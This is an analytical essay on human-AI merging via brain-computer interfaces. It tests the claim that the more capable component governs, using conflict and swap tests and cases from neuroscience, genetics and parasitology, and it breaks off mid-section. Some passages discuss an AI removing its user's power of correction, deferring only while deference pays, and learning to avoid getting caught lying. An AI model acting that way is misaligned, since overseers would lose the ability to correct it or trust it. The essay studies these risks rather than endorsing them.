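# Whose Goals Govern When a Person and an AI System Are Joined

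## The question and how to tell whose goals govern

A brain-computer interface reads activity in a person's brain and turns it into commands for a computer. Some designs also send signals back into the brain. Most of these devices are still experimental medical implants. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, has put wireless chips into the brains of roughly a dozen people, and paralysed patients use them to control computers by thought, as Oreskovic reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). Some of the people who fund and build such devices also want to join human brains to artificial intelligence, so that people can keep pace with it. If they succeed, and the machine half turns out to be far more capable than the human half, whose goals would the pair pursue?

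### The proposal

The idea predates the hardware. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and would think as no brain had thought before. He compared this partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, since the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food. He contrasted it with older machinery, which only extended the operator's arm or eye while the operator supplied all the initiative and direction.

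In Licklider's partnership, humans and computers would both contribute to the thinking, but humans would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would do the routine work between decisions. Licklider said only that men would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. By Licklider's estimate, that left about five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He did not say who would set the goals after that.

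The present-day version starts from the point that Licklider put off. Musk expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin", and in the Axios interview *Elon Musk* he named symbiosis with AI as Neuralink's long-term aspiration. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He concluded that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario", because it would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other's well-being. He used "merge" loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

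Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from investors including OpenAI and Bain Capital, according to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026). Its stated mission, which OpenAI repeated in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence and so "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The founders plan to read the brain with ultrasound, helped by proteins that would attach to neurons and strengthen the signal. Most of that technology does not yet exist in a usable form, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, and the company itself plans in terms of decades. Subsense, the start-up that the futurist Ray Kurzweil joined in September 2026, wants to bring magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the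 brain through the nose; Oreskovic describes preclinical work, including some experiments on mice. So no one has yet joined a person to an AI system of the kind these companies have in mind, and any answer about who would be in charge has to come from reasoning and from other cases.

### The argument from asymmetry

A worry about the whole project fits into two premises and a conclusion.

1. The AI part of the joined system will be far more capable than the human part.
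2. The more capable part of a joined system sets its direction.
3. Therefore the AI's goals will govern the joined system.

Supporters of merging mostly accept the first premise, since it is their reason for wanting to merge. They might reply that the interface will raise the human's abilities too. It probably would, but an AI system that keeps improving will eventually outpace a fixed gain. The pseudonymous blogger niplav argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that if an interface doubles a person's speed at supervising an AI system, one doubling of the system's speed or intelligence cancels the gain.

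The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which people seldom defend. niplav offers two considerations that bear on it. One is that the machine limits what the pair can do while it is the weaker partner, but once it passes the human in most of the skills a task needs, the human becomes the bottleneck, and pairs may lose out to AI systems working alone. This is a reason to expect pressure on the human's place in the pair, but it does not show that the machine directs the pair while the pair lasts. The other is that an AI system that tries to maximise something the person does not want has a reason to remove the person's ability to interfere, because interference would lower its score. This comes closer to supporting the second premise, but it assumes that the system is a maximiser, that its goals differ from the person's, and that it can act on the reason it has.

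The numbered argument leaves out the middle assumption. If the AI's goals matched the person's exactly, the conclusion could be true and nobody would mind. niplav concludes that merging makes AI safer only if the AI already shares the person's goals or is not a maximiser. Altman's hope of one team has the same gap, because connecting two parties lets them act through one body but doesn't ensure that they care about the same things.

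### Terms

A *composite agent* is a system of two or more parts that acts as one, such as a cell with its mitochondria or a person with an implant. A *component* is a part of a composite agent that has goals of its own, or that an observer can usefully describe as having them. The second condition covers things that do not think. A fungus has no intentions, but selection shaped its ancestors to spread, and a biologist who treats spreading as its aim will predict its behaviour fairly well. Goals of this sort are *as-if goals*, and saying that a gene or a fungus "favours" an outcome is shorthand for them.

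A component *governs* when the composite agent does what that component's goals favour in cases where the components' goals conflict. A *capability asymmetry* is a large difference between components in knowledge, planning or speed. According to the second premise, capability asymmetry determines which component governs. The definitions allow this to be false, so governing must stay distinct from several things that usually accompany it.

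Being more capable does not by itself make a party's goals govern. A navigation program has data on more roads than its driver knows and plans routes faster, but the driver still chooses the destination. If "governs" meant only "is more capable", the second premise would be true by definition and therefore uninformative.

A machine can do most of the work while the person's goals still govern. In 1957 Licklider tried to track his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious as soon as they were finished, and several more putting six experiments into comparable units so that he could read off what he needed in seconds. He proposed to hand all of this to a machine. Had he done so, the machine would have done most of the work, but the question it was working on would still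 have been his.

Influence is harder to distinguish from governing, because some influence is strong. Licklider also noticed that clerical feasibility determined, to a degree that embarrassed him, which problems he attempted. The tedium of graph paper limited his choice of research, but graph paper has no goals toward which it could direct that choice. A component with goals can also have influence without governing, like an adviser whose employer listens politely but does something else whenever it matters. Even the right to decide is poor evidence of whose goals govern. Economists distinguish this right, which they call formal authority, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens.

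### The conflict test

The definition of governing suggests a way to find out whose goals govern. In the *conflict test*, an observer looks only at choices on which the components' goals disagree. Licklider gave part of the reason for ignoring the other choices. If the man and the computer both turned up relevant precedents, and the computer then proposed the course that the man's intuition already favoured, nobody could neatly separate their contributions.

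Suppose a person and an AI system are joined and make 100 decisions together. They favour the same option on 95 of them, and on the other five the pair does what the AI favours. The person gets the result they prefer 95 times and could honestly report being very satisfied with the arrangement. By the definition above, however, the person does not govern, because the AI prevailed in every disagreement and the 95 agreements would have come out the same way whichever component was in charge.

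Now suppose a second pair agrees on only 60 of 100 decisions, and the person wins 30 of the 40 conflicts. This person gets the result they prefer 90 times, so the second arrangement would score lower than the first on a satisfaction survey, even though the second person decides three-quarters of the conflicts and the first decides none. Satisfaction depends mostly on how often the person and the AI happen to agree, and they can agree often no matter whose goals govern.

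If each conflict were a fair coin toss, the AI would still win five out of five about once in 32 times, so five straight wins are decent evidence of a tilt toward the AI, while a single win is almost no evidence. The count also treats all decisions alike. A person who loses five conflicts about which music to play gets the same score as one who loses five about whether to sign a contract, though the contract losses matter more.

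### What a weighted sum adds

Some people imagine a joined mind as a blend, in which neither side rules and both count. A simple model of a blend gives each option *x* the score

V(*x*) = *w*·U<sub>human</sub>(*x*) + (1 − *w*)·U<sub>AI</sub>(*x*)

and has the composite agent choose the option with the highest score. U<sub>human</sub> measures how good the option is by the person's goals, U<sub>AI</sub> measures how good it is by the AI's, and *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the person. At *w* = 1 only the person's goals matter, and at *w* = 0 only the AI's do.

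Suppose both components rate *x* above *y*. Then U<sub>human</sub>(*x*) − U<sub>human</sub>(*y*) is positive, and so is the same difference for the AI. Any weighted average of two positive numbers is positive, so the pair chooses *x* at every value of *w*. An observer therefore learns nothing about *w* from such choices, however many they watch.

Conflicts do carry information. Let the person rate *x* above *y* by an amount *h*, and let the AI rate *y* above *x* by an amount *a*. The pair picks *x* only when *w*·*h* is greater than (1 − *w*)·*a*, which rearranges to

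*w* > *a* / (*a* + *h*).

If the person cares a lot (*h* = 0.4) and the AI little (*a* = 0.1), the person wins whenever their weight *w* is above 0.2, so a loss shows that *w* is at most 0.2. If the person cares little (*h* = 0.1) and the AI a lot (*a* = 0.4), the person wins only if *w* is above 0.8, so a loss shows hardly anything about *w*. For the pair that made 100 decisions, a weight of 0.7 would fit the record if the person barely cared about the five conflicts they lost, and they might win a sixth over something they cared about a lot. The most informative conflicts are those in which one side has much at stake and the other very little.

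The weight *w* is meaningful only if both scales share a common range, such as 0 for the worst outcome in the whole set of decisions to 1 for the best. Multiplying U<sub>AI</sub> by ten leaves the AI's goals unchanged but gives them ten times the pull at the same *w*. Blending can also lead the pair to a compromise that neither would pick alone. If the person rates three options 1, 0.8 and 0, and the AI rates them 0, 0.8 and 1, the pair takes the middle option for any *w* between 0.2 and 0.8. Over that range neither component fully governs, so it is better to treat governing as a matter of degree.

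### The swap test

The conflict test fails where one component can change what the other wants. An AI system that persuaded its user before each decision would leave no conflicts on the record, and the user would be content every time. A brain interface with write access might go further and act on the neurons themselves. niplav points out that human brains have had practice at resisting manipulation by speech but presumably none at resisting it at the neural level. OpenAI also expects interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. If the AI produces the only record of what the person intended, that record can hardly show the two in conflict. An observer needs evidence of the person's goals from some other source, ideally from before the two were joined.

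The *swap test* avoids part of this problem. We change one component's goals, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the whole changes direction. Suppose we replace the person in the first pair with someone who disagrees with the AI on 40 of the 100 decisions. If the AI governs, the pair makes the same 100 choices as before, and the new person gets their preferred result only 60 times. If the person governs, the choices change to match the new person's preferences.

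The swap test also gives the right answer when an AI faithfully serves a less capable user. Suppose the AI does all of the planning and nearly all of the work, but its only goal is to carry out what the user wants. The user governs this pair, even though an onlooker might think the AI is in charge, because swapping the user's goals would change everything the pair does.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a closely related idea to test by experiment which parts of a system are agents. Roughly, it counts a system as an agent if the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In its smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can try to go left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way one time in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore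 wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, and the mouse learns of this, the odds reverse and it goes left. That switch is the evidence that the mouse is after the cheese.

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider, even though it reduces the flow as well as any designed plug would. Kenton and colleagues present such counterfactual adaptation as a way to tell directed influence from incidental influence. By this distinction, the influence of Licklider's graph paper is incidental.

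Kenton and colleagues keep the mouse's goal fixed and change what its actions achieve, which reveals the goal. The swap test instead changes one component's goal while keeping the world fixed, which shows whether that goal affects the behaviour of the whole. Someone studying a composite agent may need both, starting with Kenton and colleagues' experiment to learn each component's goal.

They also distinguish wanting something for itself from wanting it as a means to something else, which is useful for joined systems. The mouse cares about its position only because position leads to cheese. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is. An AI might likewise defer to its user only because deference currently brings something else, such as further use or a good rating. If deference stopped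 bringing that, the AI would be expected to stop deferring, whereas an AI whose goal was to fulfil the user's wishes would continue.

The method groups decisions and the values behind them into agents by testing which decisions respond to which values, but it does not determine whose goals govern. If one shared output responded to both the person's values and the AI's, the method would group both sets of values into a single agent without showing their relative weight. It is also guaranteed to identify agents correctly only under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change the experimenter makes. People do not respond optimally, and trained AI systems often do not either.

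If a heater is rewired to cool the room, the installed thermostat carries on as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that made it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues place most trained AI systems in the same position, because a system whose training has ended will not usually adapt until someone retrains it. The same applies to as-if goals, since a single fungus may be as fixed as a thermostat while the lineage that selection acts on can adapt. When a person is joined to an AI, then, the component whose goals need swapping may be outside the person's head. If a company's aims shaped the AI's goals, and the pair's choices would shift with those aims, the company has a claim to govern, even though inspecting the person or the machine would not reveal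 it.

### The power of correction

Both tests show who governs at the time of testing, but they are less informative about whether the arrangement would survive a serious dispute. An employer may let a trusted assistant decide everything for a year, including the few matters on which they disagree, and then dismiss the assistant in an afternoon. Throughout that year, the employer had the *power of correction*, the ability of one component to alter, replace or remove another.

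This power explains why the conflict test can mislead when the conflicts are small. A component that could overrule its partner at will may not do so over minor matters, which makes the partner look like the one in charge. An observer should ask what would happen if the losing side cared enough to use whatever powers it has. Both sides may also have this power, or using it may require too great a sacrifice. A patient who speaks only through an implant can, in principle, have a surgeon remove it, but would then lose the ability to speak.

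niplav's incentive argument for the second premise is that even if the person could overwrite the AI's policy at any moment, an AI with different goals would be under strong pressure to take that ability away. This pressure matters only if the AI has some means of acting on it. An interface that only reads from the brain gives the AI fewer means than one that also writes to it, though an AI that can choose what its user sees still has some. So the second premise might hold for some joined systems and fail for others with the same capability asymmetry, depending on which component can correct the other.

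The second premise can be checked against composite agents that already exist, and supporters of merging suggest the first one, the human brain. Musk has described phones and computers as a "tertiary layer" on top of the limbic system, which has its drives, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. niplav calls the comparison leaky, because the limbic system is not a cleverer optimiser than the cortex with different goals. niplav is right that the limbic system is not the cleverer part, which makes the brain a useful test. If the limbic system governs anyway, that counts against the premise.

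## The brain: drives and the cortex that serves them

Musk believes that the limbic system governs the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. "Limbic system" is a loose term for a group of structures deep in the brain that deal with emotion, memory and basic drives. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he describes the cortex as much the smarter of the two and yet "largely in service to the limbic system". His example is that people put an enormous amount of thought into getting sex, mostly with no wish for children, and now put an enormous amount of computing into it too, through dating apps. When Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, Musk answered that they might be a "source of will". The drives would supply a purpose, the cortex would work out how to pursue it, and in a benign scenario the AI would be "simply trying to make the human limbic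 system happy".

Musk makes the same claim in remarks on the quotation site organism.earth, where he says that the limbic system runs people and that they are mostly wrong to think their reasoning does. He expects that if billions of people merged with AI, the outcome for humanity would be "the sum of human will". Brown, in *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. ‘superintelligence’ to the brain*, quotes him on a digital third layer that would be "vastly more intelligent than the cortex" and would still coexist peacefully with the cortex and the limbic system.

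The cortex is far more capable than the limbic system and still serves it. By analogy, an AI could be far more capable than the cortex and still serve the person.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar claim in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued that reason can discover what is true and which actions lead to which results, but that a discovery moves only people who care about the result. Someone who learns that a road leads to Edinburgh will take it only if they want to go to Edinburgh. Reason can still change what people do by showing that the thing they fear does not exist or that their plan will not work, and the passion then gives way. Hume thought that when reason seems to overpower a passion directly, a calm passion, such as concern for one's future, has beaten a violent one.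 Musk's version, unlike Hume's, depends on where in the head the passions are, because his comparison with AI requires two parts, one cleverer than the other.

### How a simple part can direct a clever one

Hume explains why thinking needs a source of goals, but not how a crude mechanism could give goals to a sophisticated one. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes an answer proposed by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. He divides the brain into two parts by how they get their abilities. The *learning subsystem*, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at birth and learns over a lifetime to model the world and make plans. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on rules that evolution has largely fixed. Byrnes puts more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume in the learning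 subsystem, which the much smaller steering subsystem directs by sending it reward signals.

A simple learning rule shows how this can work:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

*V* is the learner's estimate of how good an action is, *r* is the reward that follows the action, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the estimate changes. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The activity of some dopamine neurons changes much as this error does.

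A learner with *α* = 0.1 starts with both estimates at zero and tries two actions twenty times each. Eating brings a reward of 1 and company brings 0.2. The estimates reach about 0.88 for eating and 0.18 for company, so the learner goes for food. If the steering part swaps the rewards, the same learner goes for company. A quicker learner with *α* = 0.5 reaches about 0.88 for eating in three tries and also goes for food. In this model nothing about the learner, including its ability, affects which action it ends up preferring, because the reward *r* comes from outside it.

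Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception. The learning parts of their brains have much the same structure, but their steering subsystems reward different things.

Most human goals are harder to explain than a taste for food. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire may feel ashamed, but nothing in the hypothalamus represents "scientist" or "admire". Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A circuit that predicts laughter might begin with tickling, which combines slight signs of danger with basic safety. As the child grows, the circuit comes to respond to jokes and awkward silences too. An innate response thus becomes attached to ideas that evolution could not have built in. The learning subsystem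 also has a large influence on these responses, because its learned concepts determine which situations set off shame or laughter.

The evidence for this account is suggestive. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is roughly what one would expect if evolution stored its specific instructions there and built the rest by repeating a general-purpose design, though a count of cell types doesn't show that one region trains another. Research on songbirds comes closer to showing that. When a young bird practises, some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from its tutor's song. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. Asterisk still describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

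### Switching on hunger

In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2010) tested whether a small drive centre can direct a whole animal by switching one on in mice. AgRP neurons are in the hypothalamus and are named after a protein they release. The researchers used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into these cells, so that pulses of blue light through an implant in the skull would make them fire. Activating only 800 of them, out of roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, set off voracious eating within minutes. The mice ate more when more of the cells responded to light, or when the pulses came faster or lasted longer. They had no training or earlier experience of the light, and they ate rather than drank.

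AOCS's *How to control eating behavior--in mice* (2011) adds that the stimulated mice ate about 20 times as much in an hour as control mice, even in the morning, when mice usually rest. They stopped as soon as the light went off. Activating a neighbouring group of cells, the POMC neurons, made mice eat nearly 40 per cent less over a day and lose 7 per cent of their body weight.

*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016) offers better evidence that the light gave mice a goal rather than simply triggering a chewing reflex. Earlier recordings had shown that AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, so it was unclear how they could drive eating. Chen and colleagues activated the neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the chamber, turned the light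 off and only then offered food. The mice ate almost as much as mice that had gone without food overnight. The effect appeared on the first trial and was absent in mice without the light-sensitive protein. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 grams to 0.34 grams. Waiting half an hour between light and food reduced the effect only modestly.

In a further test, mice that had learned to press a lever for food had to press more times for each successive pellet. After an hour of stimulation, they pressed the working lever 223 times on average and a dummy lever 28 times. The neurons had stopped firing by then, and the mice were using a learned skill to get what the neurons had made them want. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons make food more rewarding and that their activity is itself rewarding. Other researchers silenced the same neurons in hungry mice and found that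 the mice then spent more time in the chamber where the silencing had taken place, as if hunger were unpleasant. Researchers disagree about whether the signal attracts or repels, but in either case the rest of the brain learns from it.

To test how AgRP neurons affect an animal's sense of its own state, Siemian et al. (2021) trained mice to give one response when they had fasted and another when they were full. When the researchers activated these neurons in full mice, the mice gave the response for fasting.

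These experiments come close to a swap test. The researchers changed one drive and left the cortex alone, and the whole animal's behaviour changed to match. The conflict test would have shown nothing, because a mouse that feels hungry does not resist eating.

The results are narrower than Musk's claim. A fed mouse in a safe box with a full food cup has little reason not to eat. People often do have reasons, and they sometimes act on them despite hunger. They diet and keep religious fasts, and some hunger strikers have starved to death. Hume would answer that another passion was stronger, and Byrnes likewise traces all motivation, including the wish to understand the universe, back to the steering subsystem. They may be right, but if every motive counts as a drive, then drives govern by definition and evidence from the brain can't test the claim. The claim has content only if researchers can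 find the signal that overrode hunger, as they found the hunger neurons, and nobody has done that for a hunger strike.

### What the layered picture gets wrong

When Musk described the limbic system to Fridman, he called its elements primitive and said that "basically even reptiles have" them. This idea comes from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who held that the human brain consists of three brains that evolved one after another. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, MacLean thought each had "its own special intelligence" and its own memory. But the basal ganglia, which he assigned to the reptile stage, already appear in the earliest jawed fish.

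*Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Joseph Cesario and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers who study the evolution of nervous systems discredited this picture long ago, although psychology textbooks still repeat it. Evolution did not add new structures on top of unchanged old ones.

This criticism does not apply to Byrnes's division, which depends on how each part gets its abilities and not on which part came first. His boundary differs from Musk's, because he puts the hippocampus, usually counted as part of the limbic system, in the learning subsystem. The hypothalamus is the better candidate for the part that governs.

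Musk's analogy is weaker, because he uses the history of the brain to argue that a third layer can be added on top and serve the others. The limbic system and the cortex evolved together over hundreds of millions of years, so the cortex was never added to a finished limbic system. One genome builds both, and if the cortex gets the animal killed, the hypothalamus dies too. Selection therefore had a very long time to remove brains in which the learning part failed to respond to the steering part. An AI attached to an adult brain would not have gone through that selection.

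Damage to the frontal lobes raises a different difficulty. Eslinger and Damasio (1985), in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation*, described a man, EVR, whose surgeons had removed parts of both frontal lobes along with a tumour. His intelligence-test scores stayed well above average, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt, and could spend hours deciding where to eat dinner. If the cortex only worked out how to satisfy the drives, losing part of it should have made him worse at reasoning, but it impaired his decisions instead.

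Someone who accepts Byrnes's account can reply that the operation destroyed some of the places where the brain keeps its learned estimates of value, the *V* in the formula. That is plausible, but it means the critics are partly right. The drives may have trained EVR's values, but by adulthood those values were partly in the cortex, and he could not act on them without it. The drives and the values they train are distinct, and either can go wrong without the other.

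The learning part can also act on the signal. Drugs that imitate incretins, hormones that the gut releases after a meal, now help many people lose weight. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* reports experiments indicating that such drugs quiet the hunger neurons in mice. Mice that had gone five hours without food ate less after the drug, and activating the neurons with light partly restored their eating. The researchers caution that this does not yet establish cause. Still, a person who takes such a drug is using a plan to change a drive. The hypothalamus has no comparable way to remove a plan, so the drives do not hold all the power to correct.

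### Genes and the brains they build

The steering subsystem itself came from somewhere. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins treated genes as having as-if goals of their own, above all to leave copies, and described their relation to the brain in terms of government: "Genes are the primary policy-makers; brains are the executives." Genes act by controlling which proteins a cell makes, which is far too slow for dodging a predator. So they do their work beforehand by building a nervous system, and the nervous system then acts without them. Dawkins compared them to a programmer who writes a chess program and cannot touch the board once play has begun. (He later extended the idea to genes that affect bodies other than their own, which matters for parasites.)

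Dawkins also noticed that brains had taken over more and more of the policy as they developed. He imagined an end point, not yet reached by any species, where the genes give the brain only one instruction, to do whatever seems best to keep them alive. Evolution could hardly have taught that instruction by reward. An animal that learned only from survival and reproduction would learn too late, when it was already dead or childless. As Asterisk explains, evolution instead provided intermediate rewards, such as the pleasures of food, warmth, play and certain kinds of mate. These rewards stand in for reproduction, and for most of human history they tracked it well enough.

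Contraception lets a couple have sex for years without having a child, and in a later edition of the book Dawkins gave this as an everyday example of brains rebelling against genes. The conflict is clear because the genes' as-if goals favour children and the couple gets the reward of sex without them. Since reliable contraceptives became common, the couple's goals have very often prevailed. Only natural selection can correct this in the genes' favour. If a direct wish for children is partly heritable, people who have it will leave more descendants and the wish will spread, but this takes many generations. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, less than three generations ago.

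The escape from the genes is only partial. People still pursue food, safety, status and sex, and many want children for their own sake, so human behaviour still serves the genes in most respects. The cortex also still serves the drives, but it can satisfy a drive without producing the result that the drive evolved to bring about.

Musk uses recreational sex as an example of a clever part of the brain working hard for a simple one. The example also shows that the clever part can satisfy a signal without serving the signal's purpose. Similarly, an AI that worked to make the human limbic system happy might keep a person pleased while neglecting things that normally come with that pleasure, such as friends and health.

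### Who would own the signal for an attached AI

The brain is an exception to the rule that the more capable part sets the direction, but only as long as the less capable part controls the teaching signal, which takes more than producing it. The hypothalamus has sources of information that do not depend on the cortex, such as the hormones leptin and ghrelin, which indicate how much energy the body has in store. Elsewhere in the steering subsystem, the superior colliculus detects movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. The cortex has some influence, since learned cues that food is coming also quiet the hunger neurons. But a cortex that concludes the body is well fed cannot make hormone levels match that conclusion. The cortex also keeps learning for as long as the animal lives, so its training never ends and the teaching signal continues to shape it.

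An attached AI would probably meet none of these conditions by default. A company would have trained it, using rewards the company chose, before a surgeon connected it to anyone. The person's hypothalamus would have played no part in that training. If the AI had stopped learning by the time of the operation, the person's pleasure or distress could still reach it, but only as information about the person, and the AI's existing goals would determine how it used that information. Like EVR before his operation, the AI would have values it had learned earlier, but it would have learned them from a source outside the person's body.

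A designer might therefore let the AI go on learning after the operation, with signals from the person's brain as its reward. Byrnes has considered a similar arrangement, with a person in the role of an AI's steering subsystem, and does not see how to make it work. An AI that thought at human speed might have ten thoughts a second, each needing a reward, and he expects such systems to run ten to a hundred times faster. Musk estimates that a person's communication averages less than one bit per second over a day. At that rate, the person could send less than a tenth of a bit about each thought, even if the AI thought only at human speed. The person could instead reward only the AI's visible actions, but Byrnes argues that this would teach an AI not to get caught lying, rather than not to lie.

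The objection about speed may weaken. Musk has suggested that implants might reach a megabit per second within about five years, and the limbic system produces its signals automatically, without the person having to stop and judge. But judging the AI's thoughts would remain hard at any speed, because the person would have to understand them first. The company would also still own the software that converted brain activity into reward. It could decide which activity counted as approval and how much weight to give it, and change both in an update.

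An interface that writes to the brain as well as reading from it would add a more direct problem, because it could produce the person's approval. The hunger experiments show that this might not require changing much in the brain. The mice kept their own drives and skills, and their cortex still served their hunger, but the people who controlled the light decided when they were hungry.

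## Parasites that steer their hosts

Aponte and colleagues needed a virus, a light source and a skull implant to make a fed mouse eat. Some parasites change an animal's behaviour just as sharply, and several have no nervous system. They are a harder test of the second premise than the brain is, because the brain's simple part evolved alongside its clever part and dies with it, while a parasite comes from outside and often gains from something that kills its host. One fungus makes an ant climb a plant and die there in a position that suits the fungus, which would not happen if the more capable component always set the direction.

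Biologists call this *host manipulation*. A parasite changes its host's behaviour, and the change helps the parasite to spread.

### Genes that act on other bodies

An organism's *phenotype* is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as its eye colour or the way it runs. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that these traits can extend beyond the organism's body. A beaver's genes affect how it builds its dam, and a better dam helps those genes to survive, so he counted the dam as part of the beaver's phenotype. The same reasoning applies to traits in another animal's body. One of his examples was a snail that grows a thicker shell when a fluke, a kind of flatworm, lives inside it. The thicker shell protects the snail but uses resources that could have gone into offspring. The fluke gets the protection without that loss, so Dawkins suggested that fluke genes might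 be responsible for the thicker shell.

*The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Hafer‐Hahmann, 2026) treats host manipulation as a prime example of the extended phenotype. Its examples include grasshoppers that leap into water, where the worms inside them breed, and ants that look like berries to the birds their parasites need to reach.

A parasitic worm's genes help to cause its host's behaviour if worms with different genes produce different behaviour in similar hosts. This amounts to a swap test that changes the parasite's genes and holds the host fixed. Hafer‐Hahmann cites her own earlier experiment, in which host manipulation responded rapidly to selection. That could not have happened unless the parasites varied in genes that affect their hosts.

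### The jewel wasp

The jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*, feeds its young on live American cockroaches, which are bigger than the wasp. It could not easily carry a paralysed cockroach to its nest. Its venom instead leaves the cockroach able to walk but without the drive to start walking.

The jewel wasp stings its host twice. *Sensory Arsenal on the Stinger of the Parasitoid Jewel Wasp* reports that the first sting, in the thorax, paralyses the front legs for three to five minutes. During that time the wasp pushes its stinger through the soft neck into the head, where sensors on the stinger may help it recognise the brain. *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior through downmodulation of brain central complex* (Rana, Adams and Libersat, 2023) describes experiments with radioactively labelled venom. About 80 per cent of it went into the brain and the rest into a second nerve centre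 in the head. The highest dose was in and around the central complex, a brain region that helps control walking. When experimenters removed the brain beforehand, the wasp kept its stinger in the head much longer, often at least ten times as long.

The cockroach then grooms itself for about half an hour. For the next three to seven days, according to *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion*, it cannot start or sustain walking on its own. The wasp breaks off the cockroach's antennae, drinks from the stumps, leads it to a nest, lays an egg on its leg and seals the nest with leaves and pebbles. *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom* reports that the larva hatches about three days later, pierces the soft cuticle near the base of the leg and feeds, and that the cockroach does not react.

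The venom stops a cockroach from running from threats, but the cockroach can still turn itself over, fly and swim. To see how the venom affects the brain, Rana and colleagues put electrodes into the central complex of live cockroaches and injected 27 billionths of a litre of venom there. The neurons' firing fell for about ten minutes, recovered for up to 25, and then declined again for up to two hours. Activity in a leg muscle also fell. In cockroaches stung by a wasp, signals from the head to the nerve centres that drive the legs were weaker.

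As a control, the researchers injected salt water, which had no effect. They also injected procaine, an anaesthetic, which cut the firing rate from about 8 spikes a second to 0.15. The neurons recovered within an hour and a half, so the procedure itself did not permanently silence them. Rana and colleagues call the sequence from brain to leg plausible but unproven. It fits earlier work in which procaine in the same region stopped or shortened cockroaches' spontaneous walks.

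The wasp removes one of the cockroach's drives and then steers it by pulling on an antenna, without putting a route to the nest into its brain. The cockroach walks using its own legs and balance. The two animals' as-if goals conflict completely over whether the cockroach stays or runs, and for those few days the outcome favours the wasp. But the wasp has a brain too, so this case does not show that an organism without one can take charge of an animal.

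### The fungus and the ant

Fungi of the *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* group infect carpenter ants over several weeks. Towards the end, an infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant, bites into the vein of a leaf and dies with its jaws clamped. The fungus then grows out of the body and releases spores. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* reports that infected ants always died after biting, and that the fungus cannot develop further unless the ant dies. Some seemed to stay alive for as long as six hours in that position, twitching their legs. They ignored ants of other species that came close, whereas healthy ants attacked such ants on their trails.

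When the ant bit, its head was full of fungal cells. They lay between the muscle fibres and around the brain, but not inside it. The jaw muscles had wasted away, which probably helps keep the jaws locked.

Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, mapped the infection in more detail. They took electron-microscope images of an infected ant's tissue slice by slice, trained software to tell fungal cells from ant cells, and rebuilt the tissue in three dimensions. They found fungal cells throughout the body except in the brain. Many had joined into networks that wrapped around muscle fibres, and some had grown into the fibres. Two members of the team told NIGMS, the American institute that funds basic medical research, that these networks were in both the leg and the jaw.

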